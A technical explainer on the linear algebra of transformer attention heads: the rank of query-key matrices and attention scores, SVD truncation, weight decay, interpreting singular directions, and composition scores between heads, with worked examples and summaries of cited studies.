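At the 90% threshold, W_QK in GPT-2 small has an effective rank of 49, while the scores have an effective rank of only 2. The effective rank of the scores depends much more on the threshold than that of W_QK does, and rises to 18 at 99%.

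The gap arises because the scores depend on how much the residual vectors vary along each direction. Let Ω be the average of q q^T over the attending tokens, as in the distance between keys defined earlier, and let C be the covariance of the keys. For a text of N tokens, the squared singular values of the centred score matrix, before division by √d_head, are N² times the eigenvalues of ΩC. If residual vectors had mean zero and varied equally in all directions, Ω and C would be multiples of W_Q W_Q^T and W_K W_K^T. The scores and the weights would then have spectra of the same shape, but in real text residual vectors vary mostly in a few directions. The spectrum of the scores does not depend on head coordinates, because M also cancels in the eigenvalues of ΩC.

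Centring alone can make a difference. Suppose the tokens in the running example are the three basis vectors and there is no mask. The score matrix is then W_QK itself, and subtracting the row means leaves

[[1, 0, −1], [−1.33, 0.67, 0.67], [1, 0, −1]]

The squared singular values are now 6.24 and 0.43, so one component accounts for 94% of the total instead of 67%. The effective rank at 90% has fallen from 2 to 1, although the weights have not changed.

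A preference that every attending token shares, such as strong attention to the first token of a text, adds only one component to the scores. This may help explain why a single component accounts for 72% of the squared total in GPT-2's median head. If so, a low rank can reflect a shared preference that has little to do with the text's content.

*Efficient Low Rank Attention for Long-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the singular values of the queries and keys themselves fall quickly in Qwen2.5-7B and a version of LLaMA-3-8B. These singular values depend on head coordinates, so they don't show how many directions the head's function requires.

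Keeping enough components to reach 90% of the squared total does not preserve attention closely. When Lee kept only the 10 strongest components, between 16% and 23% of a position's attention moved to different tokens, depending on the model (the absolute changes in its attention weights summed to between 0.31 and 0.46). Even with 20 components, 9% to 15% moved.

Lee concludes that the text, rather than the weights, makes attention compressible, and that the important directions change with every context. The low rank of the scores supports the first claim, but Lee analysed each passage separately and did not check whether different passages use different directions. The spectra of the scores and of W_QK are also not fully comparable, because the scores include rotary positions in four of the models and W_QK does not. The nearly flat spectrum of the weights is weak evidence about learning,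 since a head with random weights would also spread its strength over most of its 64 directions.

### How much of the rank budget real data uses

*SVD-Attention*, from October 2026, tests whether a head can do without some of its directions on every text. It takes the SVD of each head's W_QK and gives every pair of singular directions (a mode) the score

I_k = σ_k √(a_k b_k)

Here a_k is the variance of the tokens' residual vectors along the query-side direction u_k, and b_k is their variance along the key-side direction v_k, both averaged over a set of calibration texts. The method keeps the smallest number of modes whose scores add up to a fraction 1 − ε of the total and discards the rest without retraining.

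The study applied this to seven pretrained language and image models. One test used RoBERTa-base on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions whose answers are passages in a text. F1 measures the overlap between a model's answers and the correct ones on a scale from 0 to 100. Truncating the heads in the last four of the model's 12 layers had little effect:

| | Unmodified | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
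| Mean modes kept, out of 64 | 64 | 49 | 38 | 29 |
| F1 | 83.01 | 83.24 | 83.09 | 82.85 |

Removing more than half of the modes from heads in these layers therefore lowered F1 by 0.16. The result also held with as few as 100 calibration examples. This suggests that, contrary to Lee's conclusion, a fixed choice of directions can work for many texts, though it keeps far more directions than the ranks of 2 to 11 that Lee found for single passages.

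Truncating other layers lowered performance much more. Truncating the middle four layers of RoBERTa-base at ε = 0.3 reduced F1 to 52.23. On NewsQA, a similar set of questions about news articles, MiniLM scored 55.58 after truncation in its last three layers and 5.94 after truncation in the three layers before them.

Using real data to choose the modes also made a difference. With the middle layers of RoBERTa-base truncated on NewsQA, ranking modes by singular value alone gave an F1 of 20.73, compared with 59.77 for the full score, even though the singular-value ranking kept about ten more modes per head. In an image classifier, the two rankings gave similar results, 76.12% and 76.86% respectively.

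The study reports that its method identifies the layers where truncation is safe, but gives no explicit rule for choosing them. In the image classifier ViT-B, at ε = 0.1, truncating the first three layers saved 2.47% of the computation, while truncating layers 6 to 8 saved 0.76%. The study labelled layers 6 to 8 as redundant, even though more could be discarded from the first three layers according to the score. Accuracy was slightly higher after truncating layers 6 to 8 (77.94% rather than 77.22%). If measured accuracy guided the choice, the contrast between the chosen layers and the others is weaker evidence that the score can predict damage.

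The score I_k can also discard a mode that affects attention. Mode k contributes σ_k (u_k · x_i)(v_k · x_j) to the attention score. If v_k · x_j is the same for every attended token, I_k is zero and the softmax cancels the contribution. If u_k · x_i is the same for every attending token, I_k is also zero, but the softmax doesn't cancel the contribution because it still varies with j.

The leading mode of the running example has this problem. The three basis vectors all have the same component, 0.58, along u_1 = (0.58, 0.58, 0.58), so I_1 = 0. Yet removing this mode raises the third token's score by 0.67 relative to the other two, whichever token is attending. For the first basis vector, this increases the attention weight on the third token from 0.14 to 0.21. Using the average squared component for a_k, instead of the variance, would avoid this.

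In rotary models, the method generally alters a head's scores even if the head keeps every mode. It replaces W_Q and W_K with matrices in new head coordinates, one for each mode, and the model then applies its usual rotations, which generally don't commute with the change of coordinates. The results for Llama-2-7B therefore combine this effect with that of truncation. At ε = 0.1, truncating layers 8 to 11 lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 45.30% to 44.65%, while truncating layers 4 to 7 lowered it to 40.85%.

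When removing modes from a rotary head, it is safer to keep the original head coordinates. If the columns of U and V are the retained query-side and key-side directions, replacing W_Q with W_Q U U^T and W_K with W_K V V^T gives the same truncated W_QK. Keeping every mode leaves the head unchanged.

### The low-rank bottleneck

The size of a head also limits the attention patterns it can produce. Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, consider a head without a causal mask in which d_head and d_model both equal d. They prove that if d is at least the number of tokens n, and the tokens' residual vectors are linearly independent, then for any pattern of positive attention weights, some choice of W_Q and W_K produces it exactly.

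To construct it, put the residual vectors in the columns of a matrix X. Independent columns have a left inverse X^+, with X^+ X = I. Now choose the scores S_ij = √d log A_ij, where A is the desired pattern, and set

W_QK = (X^+)^T S X^+

Then X^T W_QK X = S, and the softmax turns these scores into A.

When d is smaller than n, some attention patterns are impossible. Bhojanapalli and colleagues give an example with d = 1 and two tokens whose residual vectors are 1 and 0. The second token's query is always zero, so that token must attend equally to itself and the first token.

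The logarithm of an unmasked attention pattern equals the scores divided by √d_head, minus a constant for each row, so the logarithm has rank at most d_head + 1. Suppose each of n tokens attends to itself with weight 0.9 and splits the remaining 0.1 equally among the others. The logarithm of this pattern has rank n, so a head with d_head = 64 cannot produce it exactly for more than 65 tokens.

This restriction applies only to exact patterns. Even a head with d_head = 2 can make any number of tokens attend almost entirely to themselves if each token's query and key are at the same point on a circle, each token has a different point, and the circle is large enough.

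Bhojanapalli and colleagues varied the number of heads in BERT-large (d_model = 1,024) while keeping the number of parameters at 336 million. Going from 8 heads to 32 reduced d_head from 128 to 32 and lowered F1 on SQuAD from 90.89 to 90.45. A model with d_model = 512 and 32 heads of size 128 scored 90.95 with 319 million parameters. They recommended setting the head size to the input length. Larger heads helped in their tests, but later models have kept head sizes such as 128 while processing thousands of tokens.

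A small head also cannot compare two residual vectors across all their dimensions. The simple similarity x_i^T x_j requires W_QK to be the identity, which has rank d_model. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) tests this limit with in-context regression, where a model sees example inputs with their outputs and predicts the output for a new input. Across a range of model sizes, transformers failed unless the head size was nearly as large as the dimension of the inputs. This task depends on comparing whole vectors, so ordinary text may not need heads this large.

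### How weight decay lowers the rank

Weight decay pushes the rank down because it acts on W_Q and W_K separately, while the scores depend on their product. The nuclear norm of a matrix is the sum of its singular values. For every pair of factors,

σ_1 + σ_2 + … ≤ ½(‖W_Q‖² + ‖W_K‖²)

The proof starts from the SVD of W_QK:

1. For each singular value, σ_k = u_k^T W_QK v_k = (W_Q u_k) · (W_K v_k).
2. A dot product is at most the product of the two lengths, which is at most half the sum of their squares. So σ_k ≤ ½(‖W_Q u_k‖² + ‖W_K v_k‖²).
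3. The u's are perpendicular and have length 1, so the terms ‖W_Q u_k‖² add up to at most ‖W_Q‖². The v's give the same bound for W_K, and adding the inequalities over all k proves the claim.

The two sides of the bound are equal in the balanced coordinates described earlier, so any W_QK of rank at most d_head can reach it. Minimising the loss plus (λ/2)(‖W_Q‖² + ‖W_K‖²) over the factors is therefore the same as minimising the loss plus λ times the nuclear norm of W_QK over matrices of rank at most d_head. Kobayashi and colleagues also prove that the two problems have corresponding local minima.

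The nuclear norm penalty lowers the rank because its gradient with respect to a singular value stays the same as the value shrinks. Suppose the loss without a penalty is ½(σ − s)², which is smallest when the singular value σ equals s. Adding λσ moves the minimum to s − λ, or to zero if s is smaller than λ. A squared penalty of ½λσ² on W_QK itself would only shrink the value to s/(1 + λ). With λ = 2.5 and the values 3.46 and 2.45 from the running example, the nuclear norm penalty gives 0.96 and 0, so the rank falls to 1. The squared penalty gives 0.99 and 0.70, so the rank stays at 2.

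Developers usually train language models with AdamW, an optimiser that applies weight decay separately from the gradient of the loss. Kobayashi and colleagues could extend the result to AdamW only under simplifying assumptions, so in 2024 they tested it by training 125-million-parameter language models on 10 billion tokens. Stronger decay in the attention layers lowered the effective rank of both W_QK and W_OV, and even the common strength of 0.1 lowered it noticeably. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, changed little. With MLP decay fixed at 0.1, it was 11.72 without attention decay, 11.67 with attention decay of 0.1 and 11.70 with 0.25.

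They also found that in Llama 2, the rows of W_Q and W_K have nearly equal norms and the two sides of the inequality above nearly match. This suggests that weight decay was acting as a nuclear-norm penalty during training. It doesn't show that the rank became low, because full-rank matrices can also meet both conditions.

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* repeated the test in 2026 on larger models, using the same 95% measure. It compared 11 weight decay strengths from 0 to 1 on OLMo-2 models trained on 30 billion tokens. The rank of W_QK fell steadily as decay increased, but was still nearly full at the default of 0.1 and was roughly halved only at 1.0. W_OV stayed close to full rank even at 1.0. In Llama-2-style models, the rank of W_OV collapsed only at higher strengths, where performance also dropped.

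The two studies therefore found an effect in the same direction but of different sizes at the default setting. One possible reason is that AdamW multiplies the decay strength by the learning rate, so a strength of 0.1 can shrink the weights by different amounts in different training runs. The learning-rate schedule may matter too. OLMo-2 models trained on 210 billion tokens with a different schedule had lower ranks at 0.1 than the models trained on 30 billion tokens. Longer training alone doesn't seem to explain the lower ranks, since the fully trained public model was trained on even more text and has nearly full rank.

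## Interpreting a head's singular directions

Besides the rank of W_QK, the singular value decomposition gives pairs of directions in the residual stream, which may show what a head looks for. Let x be the residual vector of the attending token and y that of the attended token. The attention score is then a sum over the pairs:

x^T W_QK y = Σ_i (x · u_i) σ_i (v_i · y)

The running example has two pairs:

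- u_1 = (1, 1, 1)/√3 with v_1 = (2, 2, 1)/3, at strength √12
- u_2 = (1, −2, 1)/√6 with v_2 = (2, −1, −2)/3, at strength √6

When position 2 attends to position 1, x is (0, 1, 1) and y is (1, 0, 1). The first pair contributes (2/√3) × √12 × 1 = 4. The second contributes nothing, because v_2 · y = 0. The same calculation for position 2 attending to itself gives this comparison:

| Attended token | From the first pair | From the second pair | Score |
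|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Position 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The stronger pair adds 4 to both scores, so it cancels in the softmax. The head's preference for position 2 comes entirely from the weaker pair. To explain why a head prefers one token, an analyst should therefore decompose the difference between that token's score and the scores of competing tokens.

The contribution of 1 comes from two negative components, x · u_2 = −1/√6 and v_2 · y = −1. Reversing the signs of both u_2 and v_2 would make both components positive without changing the contribution, and SVD software may return either version. The signs are therefore arbitrary, but u_i and v_i must change sign together. Tokens along u_i attend more to tokens along v_i, and tokens along −u_i attend more to tokens along −v_i. These two ends of a pair may involve unrelated kinds of tokens, so each needs its own name.

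### Naming a pair

An analyst can name a pair as follows:

1. Fold the normalisation gains and biases into the weights before taking the SVD. *Beyond Components* (2025) does this for biases with the constant dimension described earlier.
2. For a quick first guess, take the dot product of u_i and v_i with every token embedding and list the tokens at both ends. This needs no text, but it is most reliable in the first layer, since later heads also read what earlier layers have added.
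3. Run the model on many texts and collect the token pairs for which (x · u_i)(v_i · y) is largest, keeping the two ends separate.
4. Describe what the collected tokens have in common.
5. Test the description on new inputs by mixing high-scoring examples with random ones and asking a judge which of them fit.
6. Set σ_i to zero and check that attention falls in the cases the description covers and stays roughly the same elsewhere.

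Step 5 matters because people and language models can find a theme in almost any list. Franco and colleagues applied a similar test to the signals that ACC++ traced, most of which use a single singular direction. A language model proposed a description of each signal, and a language model also judged whether contexts fitted that description. They called a signal interpretable if the judge accepted the description significantly more often for high-scoring contexts than for random ones.

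By this criterion, 63% of 13,406 signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, compared with 50% of 15,316 in Pythia-160M and 31% of 22,223 in Gemma-2 2B. All the signals came from 100 Mary-and-John prompts. A description that meets the criterion works better than chance but may still be incomplete. The judge's median accuracy was 0.70 for GPT-2 small and 0.60 for Gemma-2 2B.

### Directions that a head writes

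The output-value matrix, W_OV, also has singular pairs, but they are interpreted differently. Both directions in a W_QK pair describe what the head reads, one from the attending token and the other from the attended token. In a W_OV pair, one direction describes what the head reads from the attended token, and the other describes what it writes to the residual stream. The unembedding matrix turns the final residual vector into token predictions, so projecting the written direction onto it shows which tokens the head promotes directly. The same reasoning doesn't apply to W_QK directions, because W_QK writes nothing to the stream.

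Beren Millidge and Sid Black introduced this kind of projection for language-model weights in 2022. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Millidge and Black suggested different heads correspond to different topics, and that they found punctuation and less interpretable tokens more often in earlier layers. The 2025 paper applies the method to W_OV in heads that influence whether a model repeats a false statement from its prompt or recalls the true answer.

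In Pythia-6.9B, the topics of a head's singular directions only sometimes matched its effects on different kinds of question. One head that supports the true answer had directions clearly related to places and languages, as its effects had suggested. Another mattered mainly for questions about organisations, but its directions concerned food, clothing and hobbies. A third had easily readable directions about English-speaking Commonwealth countries, but their topic didn't reveal which answer the head would support. It favoured the false answer when the question asked for a location and the true answer when it asked for a language.

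In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) named directions in CLIP without running any images through the model. CLIP places images and texts in a shared space so that matching ones lie close together. They decomposed W_OV for the 16 heads in each of the last four layers of CLIP's image encoder, with 64 directions per head. Because the space also contains texts, they could express each direction a head writes as a weighted sum of a few phrases from a dictionary of concepts.

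Naming a direction by listing only its nearest phrases gave coherent but incomplete results. If the dictionary has no entry for "a red apple", the list might contain only "apple" or only "red". The method instead adds one phrase at a time, choosing phrases that resemble both the part of the direction not yet explained and the phrases already selected. For the leading direction of one head, it chose phrases such as "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter".

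Gentile and colleagues then used the names to edit the model. They tested it on Waterbirds, a set of pictures that show birds against backgrounds from the wrong habitat, after setting to zero the singular values of directions with background-related names:

| Change to the model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Remove the same number of random directions | 72.0% | 45.1% |
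| Remove whole heads chosen by an earlier method | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Remove the named background directions | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The comparison with random directions shows that the names contained useful information. But removing whole heads gave most of the same gain, so the finer division within heads added only 2.6 points on the worst group. The method also benefits from CLIP's shared space for images and text, which ordinary language models lack. Gentile and colleagues leave query-key matrices to future work.

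### Query-key pairs in trained models

In 2024, Pan and colleagues studied W_QK itself in vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. They proposed reading each pair of singular vectors as two feature directions that interact, according to *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026). *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) separates the interactions that depend on a patch's position from those that depend on its content, and measures how much each singular pair contributes to each. In a vision transformer trained on labelled images, a few of the strongest pairs account for most of the interaction.

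Cho, Yang and colleagues describe a language-model head as an information channel that its singular vectors open, in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (September 2026). Information passes from one token to another when the attending token strongly matches u_i and the attended token strongly matches both v_i and a direction that W_OV reads.

They named the top three directions of each kind in every head of Llama 3.2-1B. A language model described each direction, and an F1 score measured how well the description predicted which texts would activate that direction. One pair in layer 11 linked words about festivals to words about months, holidays and seasonal events, with scores of 0.96 and 1.00, compared with 0.143 for random predictions. In a text about Halloween, the head made a later "pumpkin" attend to "Halloween", and setting the pair's singular value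 to zero weakened this attention. Other directions in the same head responded to places.

Cho and colleagues warn that high scores don't prove a direction is meaningful, because automatic naming also produces plausible descriptions for random directions. Zeroing a direction's singular value gives better evidence. Many of their directions scored zero, possibly because they represent grammatical or other abstract functions that the naming method misses. Llama 3.2-1B uses rotary position embeddings, so a name based on W_QK alone may not hold for tokens that are far apart.

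### Symmetric and antisymmetric parts

An analyst can also ask whether attention between two tokens is mutual. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part:

S = ½(W_QK + W_QK^T),  N = ½(W_QK − W_QK^T)

Swapping the attending and attended tokens leaves S's contribution to the score unchanged and reverses the sign of N's. In the running example, position 2 scores 4 against position 1, and without a mask position 1 would score 2 against position 2. S contributes 3 to both scores, while N adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second. N contributes nothing when a token attends to itself.

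For the symmetric part, we can choose the singular pairs so that each v_i equals u_i or −u_i. Tokens along u_i attend more to one another in the first case and less in the second. For the antisymmetric part, the nonzero singular values come in equal pairs. If a is paired with b, then b is paired with −a at the same strength, so tokens along a attend more to tokens along b, while tokens along b attend less to tokens along a.

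In the example, the squared entries of S add up to 15 and those of N to 3, so the symmetric part, S, accounts for 83% of the total. S has rank 3, although W_QK has rank 2, so a head with d_head = 2 could not compute S alone. The split describes the head's behaviour but does not divide the head into two smaller ones.

Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, argue that the training task determines which part grows. The score is x_i^T W_QK x_j, so its gradient with respect to W_QK is x_i x_j^T. For each pair of tokens, training therefore adds a multiple of this matrix:

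ΔW_QK ∝ Σ_ij β_ij x_i x_j^T

where β_ij measures how token j's contribution affects the error in predicting token i. Models such as BERT learn to fill in missing words from the context on both sides. Each token can then help to predict the other, which adds both β_ij x_i x_j^T and β_ji x_j x_i^T. If the two coefficients are similar, their sum is nearly symmetric. A model that predicts the next token uses only earlier tokens, so the second term is missing.

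Saponati and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, next-token training updates produce more columns than rows with large norms in W_QK. If a column has a large norm, the corresponding coordinate of the attended token strongly affects scores. These results concern direct updates to W_QK, but real training changes W_Q and W_K separately, so the team tested the predictions on trained models.

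Their symmetry score is twice the difference between the symmetric and antisymmetric shares of the squared entries, which is 1.33 for the running example. Models trained on context from both sides had higher symmetry scores than next-token models across families that included BERT, ModernBERT, GPT, Llama 3, Phi and Mistral, and also in vision and audio models. Next-token models had more strongly dominant columns. The researchers also trained 12-layer models from scratch, in which both scores began at zero and developed the same differences. They report that starting with symmetric matrices improved language performance in models trained on context from both sides.

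Changing head coordinates doesn't affect the symmetry score, and neither does rotating the residual stream. Rotating the residual stream does change the measure of dominant columns, because it mixes the columns, so that measure describes the weights in the coordinates used in training. Saponati and colleagues also computed one matrix per layer, the product of the layer's full query and key matrices. This product is the sum of the heads' query-key matrices, so opposite asymmetries in two heads can cancel. In the rotary models, the matrix applies only at distance zero.

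### Features that are not perpendicular

Singular vectors are always perpendicular to one another, but a model may represent concepts along directions that are not. Interpretability researchers call such directions features. Suppose a head should link feature a to feature c and feature b to feature d, with

W_QK = a c^T + b d^T

Suppose a head's query-key product is acᵀ + bdᵀ, which links a to c and b to d. Let a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), and let c and d be perpendicular vectors of length 1. The query-side singular vectors lie along a + b and a − b, and the key-side ones along c + d and c − d, with singular values 1.26 and 0.63. An analyst who named these directions would describe mixtures and miss the two simple links.

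Franco and colleagues offer the most developed reply. They trained a small model whose features they could observe directly. Each token was a sum of features with random strengths, and the model had to recover these strengths from the token's vector. Its attention head had to attend when one chosen feature appeared in the attending token and another in the attended token.

With 20 features in 10 dimensions, the leading singular vectors aligned with the two chosen features. These two features also became perpendicular to the other 18. A feature's strength is harder to recover when it overlaps with other features, so training pushes features towards being perpendicular where possible. A larger model had 100 features in 50 dimensions, and its head had to detect 20 pairs. All 40 features in those pairs aligned with singular vectors.

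A theorem covers heads that need to detect only one pair. If the columns of X are the features that can appear in the attending token and x_1 is the one to detect, the trained head has

u_1 ∝ (X X^T)^−1 x_1

The direction that best detects a feature can differ from the direction that represents it. When the features spread equally in all directions, X X^T is a multiple of the identity and u_1 points along x_1. Otherwise, u_1 tilts away from the competing features. If a and b above are the only features and the head should respond to a alone, u_1 is (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to b and has a cosine of 0.8 with a. Multiplying u_1 by X X^T recovers the feature's direction.

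To test whether real features are too uneven for singular vectors to align with them, Franco and colleagues estimated GPT-2's features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into many features that are rarely active. When they made the toy model's features almost as uneven as those in GPT-2's most extreme layer, the mean cosine between singular vectors and features stayed above 0.75. The toy model is a favourable case, partly because its only head usually had fewer features to detect than dimensions. When it had more, some features had to overlap, though most singular vectors stayed aligned. The toy model's features could also move to suit its one head, whereas many heads share the same features in a real model.

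Alignment also predicts that only a few pairs should explain why a head prefers a given token, because each pair would detect one feature link. Franco and colleagues tested this on heads known to take part in the Mary-and-John task by decomposing the difference between the attended token's score and the average score of its competitors. In Pythia-160M, one to four pairs were typically enough to reach the full difference. As a control, they randomly rotated the singular vectors while keeping the singular values, and the difference was no longer concentrated in a few pairs.

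The control shows that the singular directions are special for these heads, but it doesn't show that each one represents a single concept. The count can also be too low because it ignores negative contributions. If three pairs contribute 3, 1 and −2, the total is 2, which the first pair alone exceeds. Some heads in the same task spread the difference over many pairs.

### Nearly equal singular values

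If two singular values are equal, we can rotate u_1 and u_2 within their plane and apply the same rotation to v_1 and v_2 without changing W_QK. W_QK then determines the planes but not the individual directions within them. If the two values are close but not equal, the SVD still gives definite directions, but a small change to W_QK can rotate them a lot. For example, the matrix [[1.01, 0], [0, 1]] has singular vectors along the axes, and changing each zero to 0.01 rotates them by 32 degrees.

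This is a practical concern, because Lee found that the singular values of W_QK fall slowly in trained models. When many of a head's 64 or 128 singular values are similar, small differences between training runs could change which directions the SVD returns. The experiment with 20 feature pairs didn't test this case, since Franco and colleagues gave each pair a different target strength. Their rotation control in Pythia doesn't settle the question either, because it mixed directions with very different singular values as well as directions with similar ones.

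When singular directions are unstable, it is best to name the subspace that contains them instead of each direction. To find the stable ones, an analyst can add a little random noise to W_Q and W_K, repeat the SVD, and treat only the directions that barely move as individually meaningful. Directions that mix with one another under the noise form a group, and the group's total contribution to a score is much more stable than the contribution of each member.

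### Strong directions that inputs rarely use

As an earlier example showed, a head's largest weights may lie in directions that its inputs never use. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) gives some reason to expect that strong directions do overlap with real inputs. It compares weight matrices from BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B with the predictions of random matrix theory. The largest singular values departed from the predictions, and their singular vectors overlapped considerably with directions in which the model's activations vary. The same was true of the smallest singular values, so a small value doesn't show that a direction is unused.

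That study examined individual weight matrices, so its evidence about W_QK is indirect. Cho and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the strongest pairs respond to real words. They measured how much each of 800 words changed a model's answers to 150 questions, and compared this with the word's components along each head's top three directions. Words with a greater effect on the answers had larger components, especially on the key side.

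The strongest pairs may still not determine where a head attends. In Pythia-160M, Franco and colleagues found that the largest contributions to a preference often came from pairs with some of the smallest singular values. This can happen when the stronger pair's contribution cancels in the softmax, as in the running example. Naming only a head's top three pairs, as Cho and colleagues did, could therefore miss the ones that matter for a particular text.

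The remedy is to rank pairs by how much they contribute to score differences on real text. This loses the main advantage of working from weights alone, which is that the choice of data can't bias the result. A pair that detects something rare will rank low unless the chosen texts contain it.

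## Finding which heads pass information to each other from their weights

All heads read from and write to the same residual stream, so an analyst can multiply one head's output-value matrix by a later head's matrices to estimate how strongly the two are connected, without running the model.

### Three kinds of composition

Elhage and colleagues speak of composition when a head reads what an earlier head wrote. Suppose an earlier head a has the attention pattern A^a. At position j it adds the vector

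o_j = W_OV^a Σ_m A^a_jm x_m

to the residual stream. Leaving aside normalisation and all other components, a later head b reads x_j + o_j instead of x_j. Its attention score is then

(x_i + o_i)^T W_QK^b (x_j + o_j) = x_i^T W_QK^b x_j + o_i^T W_QK^b x_j + x_i^T W_QK^b o_j + o_i^T W_QK^b o_j

In query composition, head b reads o_i at the attending position, through the left side of W_QK^b. This changes what head b looks for. In key composition, head b reads o_j at the attended position, through the right side. This changes which tokens match. (The last term of the sum combines the two.) In value composition, head b attends to position j and moves W_OV^b o_j, so the earlier head has changed what the later one carries. Each kind has its own product of weights:

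| Composition | Weights of head b that read the output | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Query | W_Q | (W_QK^b)^T W_OV^a |
| Key | W_K | W_QK^b W_OV^a |
| Value | W_V | W_OV^b W_OV^a |

The query product needs a transpose because o_i stands to the left of W_QK^b in the score.

With value composition, the two heads act like an extra head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is A^b A^a and its output-value matrix is W_OV^b W_OV^a. For example, if both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head moves information from two tokens back. Query and key composition can't be described as an extra head in this way, because they change the later head's attention pattern.

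### The composition score

To measure how strongly two heads compose, Elhage and colleagues take the Frobenius norm of the product and divide it by the norms of the two matrices. For key composition, the score is

‖W_QK^b W_OV^a‖ / (‖W_QK^b‖ ‖W_OV^a‖)

The other two scores use the other products in the table. Each score lies between 0 and 1, and doubling all of a head's weights doesn't change it.

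Suppose head b is the running example and head a reads the second entry of a residual vector and writes it along (1, 0, 1). Then W_OV^a = [[0, 1, 0], [0, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0]], with norm √2, and ‖W_QK^b‖ = √18, so the denominator is √2 · √18 = 6. The query product has one nonzero column, (4, 2, 0), so its score is √20/6 ≈ 0.75. The key product also has one nonzero column, (2, 2, 2), so its score is √12/6 ≈ 0.58.

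The score of 0.58 is no higher than chance. To see this, let u_k be the directions that head a writes and r_l the directions that head b reads, both from the singular value decompositions. Let p_k and p'_l be each direction's share of its matrix's squared singular values. The squared score is then

Σ_kl p_k p'_l (u_k · r_l)²

which is a weighted average of squared cosines. Two random directions in d_model dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/d_model, so unrelated heads score about 1/√d_model whatever their singular values. This is 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.036 in GPT-2 small. Elhage and colleagues therefore subtract the average score of random matrices with the same shapes, which they estimated by experiment.

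The score does not depend on arbitrary choices of coordinates. Changes of coordinates within a head cancel in W_QK and W_OV, and rotating the whole residual stream leaves all three norms unchanged. However, the score can change when the analyst folds the normalisation gains into the weights. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* reports that preprocessing GPT-2's weights changed the scores substantially.

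### The error in the 2021 scores

Elhage and colleagues applied the score to a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. The only significant composition in their diagram was key composition between a single first-layer head and several second-layer heads. The first-layer head attends mainly to the previous token. The second-layer heads are induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Key composition makes this possible because the first-layer head copies each token's identity one position forward. The key at each position then also carries information about the preceding token, which the induction head's query can match.

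The diagram was wrong, as Chris Olah, one of the authors, explained in a correction. The key product has four factors:

(W_Q^b)^T W_K^b W_O^a W_V^a

Multiplied out, it has d_model rows and columns. Moving a factor from one end to the other gives a product with only d_head rows and columns, such as

W_K^b W_O^a W_V^a (W_Q^b)^T

This reordering preserves the trace and the nonzero eigenvalues, and the team had written software that used it to save time. By mistake, the software also used it for the Frobenius norm, which depends on the singular values. Two small matrices show the difference:

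A = [[0, 1], [0, 0]],  B = [[1, 0], [0, 0]]

AB is the zero matrix, while BA = [[0, 1], [0, 0]]. Both products have trace 0 and only zero eigenvalues, but their Frobenius norms are 0 and 1.

A test with random head coordinates would have exposed the mistake. Changing head b's coordinates by M turns the reordered product X into M^−T X M^T, which has the same eigenvalues but generally a different norm. If X is the matrix BA above and M = diag(10, 1), the norm falls from 1 to 0.1. Testing only rotations would not have been enough, because they preserve the norm of X.

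A fast and correct calculation is possible because the squared norm is a trace. With S = W_K^b W_O^a,

‖W_QK^b W_OV^a‖² = trace of S^T (W_Q^b W_Q^bT) S (W_V^a W_V^aT)

and every matrix on the right has d_head rows and columns.

According to the correction, the faulty number measured how much an induction head builds its query from the same subspace that the previous-token head moves. Induction heads need this match, so the number picked them out and filtered out other composition. The corrected diagram shows more composition, though the link to the previous-token head is as important as before. The main addition is that two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

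The error affected only that diagram. Elhage and colleagues had also tested value composition by holding the attention patterns fixed and limiting how many heads information could pass through in succession. Paths through two heads had only a small effect on the loss, which separately supports their finding that virtual heads matter little in this model.

### Narrow channels in GPT-2

The score works less well in larger models. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, tried it on GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues had already identified which heads communicate in the Mary-and-John task. Pairs known to communicate did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

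Merullo and colleagues then split the earlier head's W_OV into its singular components and scored each one separately. For a component that writes along u_k, the singular value cancels and the score is

‖W u_k‖ / ‖W‖

where W is the later head's matrix (W_QK^T for query composition). The squared score of the whole head is the average of the squared component scores, weighted by squared singular values. This explains how a whole-matrix score can miss a real connection. Suppose a head has 64 equally strong components, of which 63 score 0.036, the level of chance, and one scores 0.2. The score for the whole head is only 0.044.

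They examined one known connection of each kind:

| Composition | Earlier head | Later head | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, which stop a repeated name from being copied | Name Mover Head 9.9 | One component of each inhibition head stands out |
| Value | Head 3.0, which detects repeated tokens | Inhibition head 7.9 | Two components of head 3.0 stand out |
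| Key | Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token | Induction head 5.5 | No component stands out |

In head 8.6, for example, the component with the third-largest singular value scored five standard deviations above the head's average. The failure for key composition may be due to the kind of information the heads have to pass on. An inhibition head only has to indicate which of two names to avoid, while an induction head has to match any of thousands of tokens, which probably takes many directions at once.

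Merullo and colleagues tested the query channels by changing the model. They measured an inhibition score, which is head 9.9's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Setting the singular value of one high-scoring component to zero generally lowered the inhibition score by 7% to 14%, although doing so in head 7.3 had little effect. When they kept only the highest-scoring component in each inhibition head, the average inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.3. When they instead kept only the component with the largest singular value, it fell to 0.04, so that component was a poor guide to a head's role in this task.

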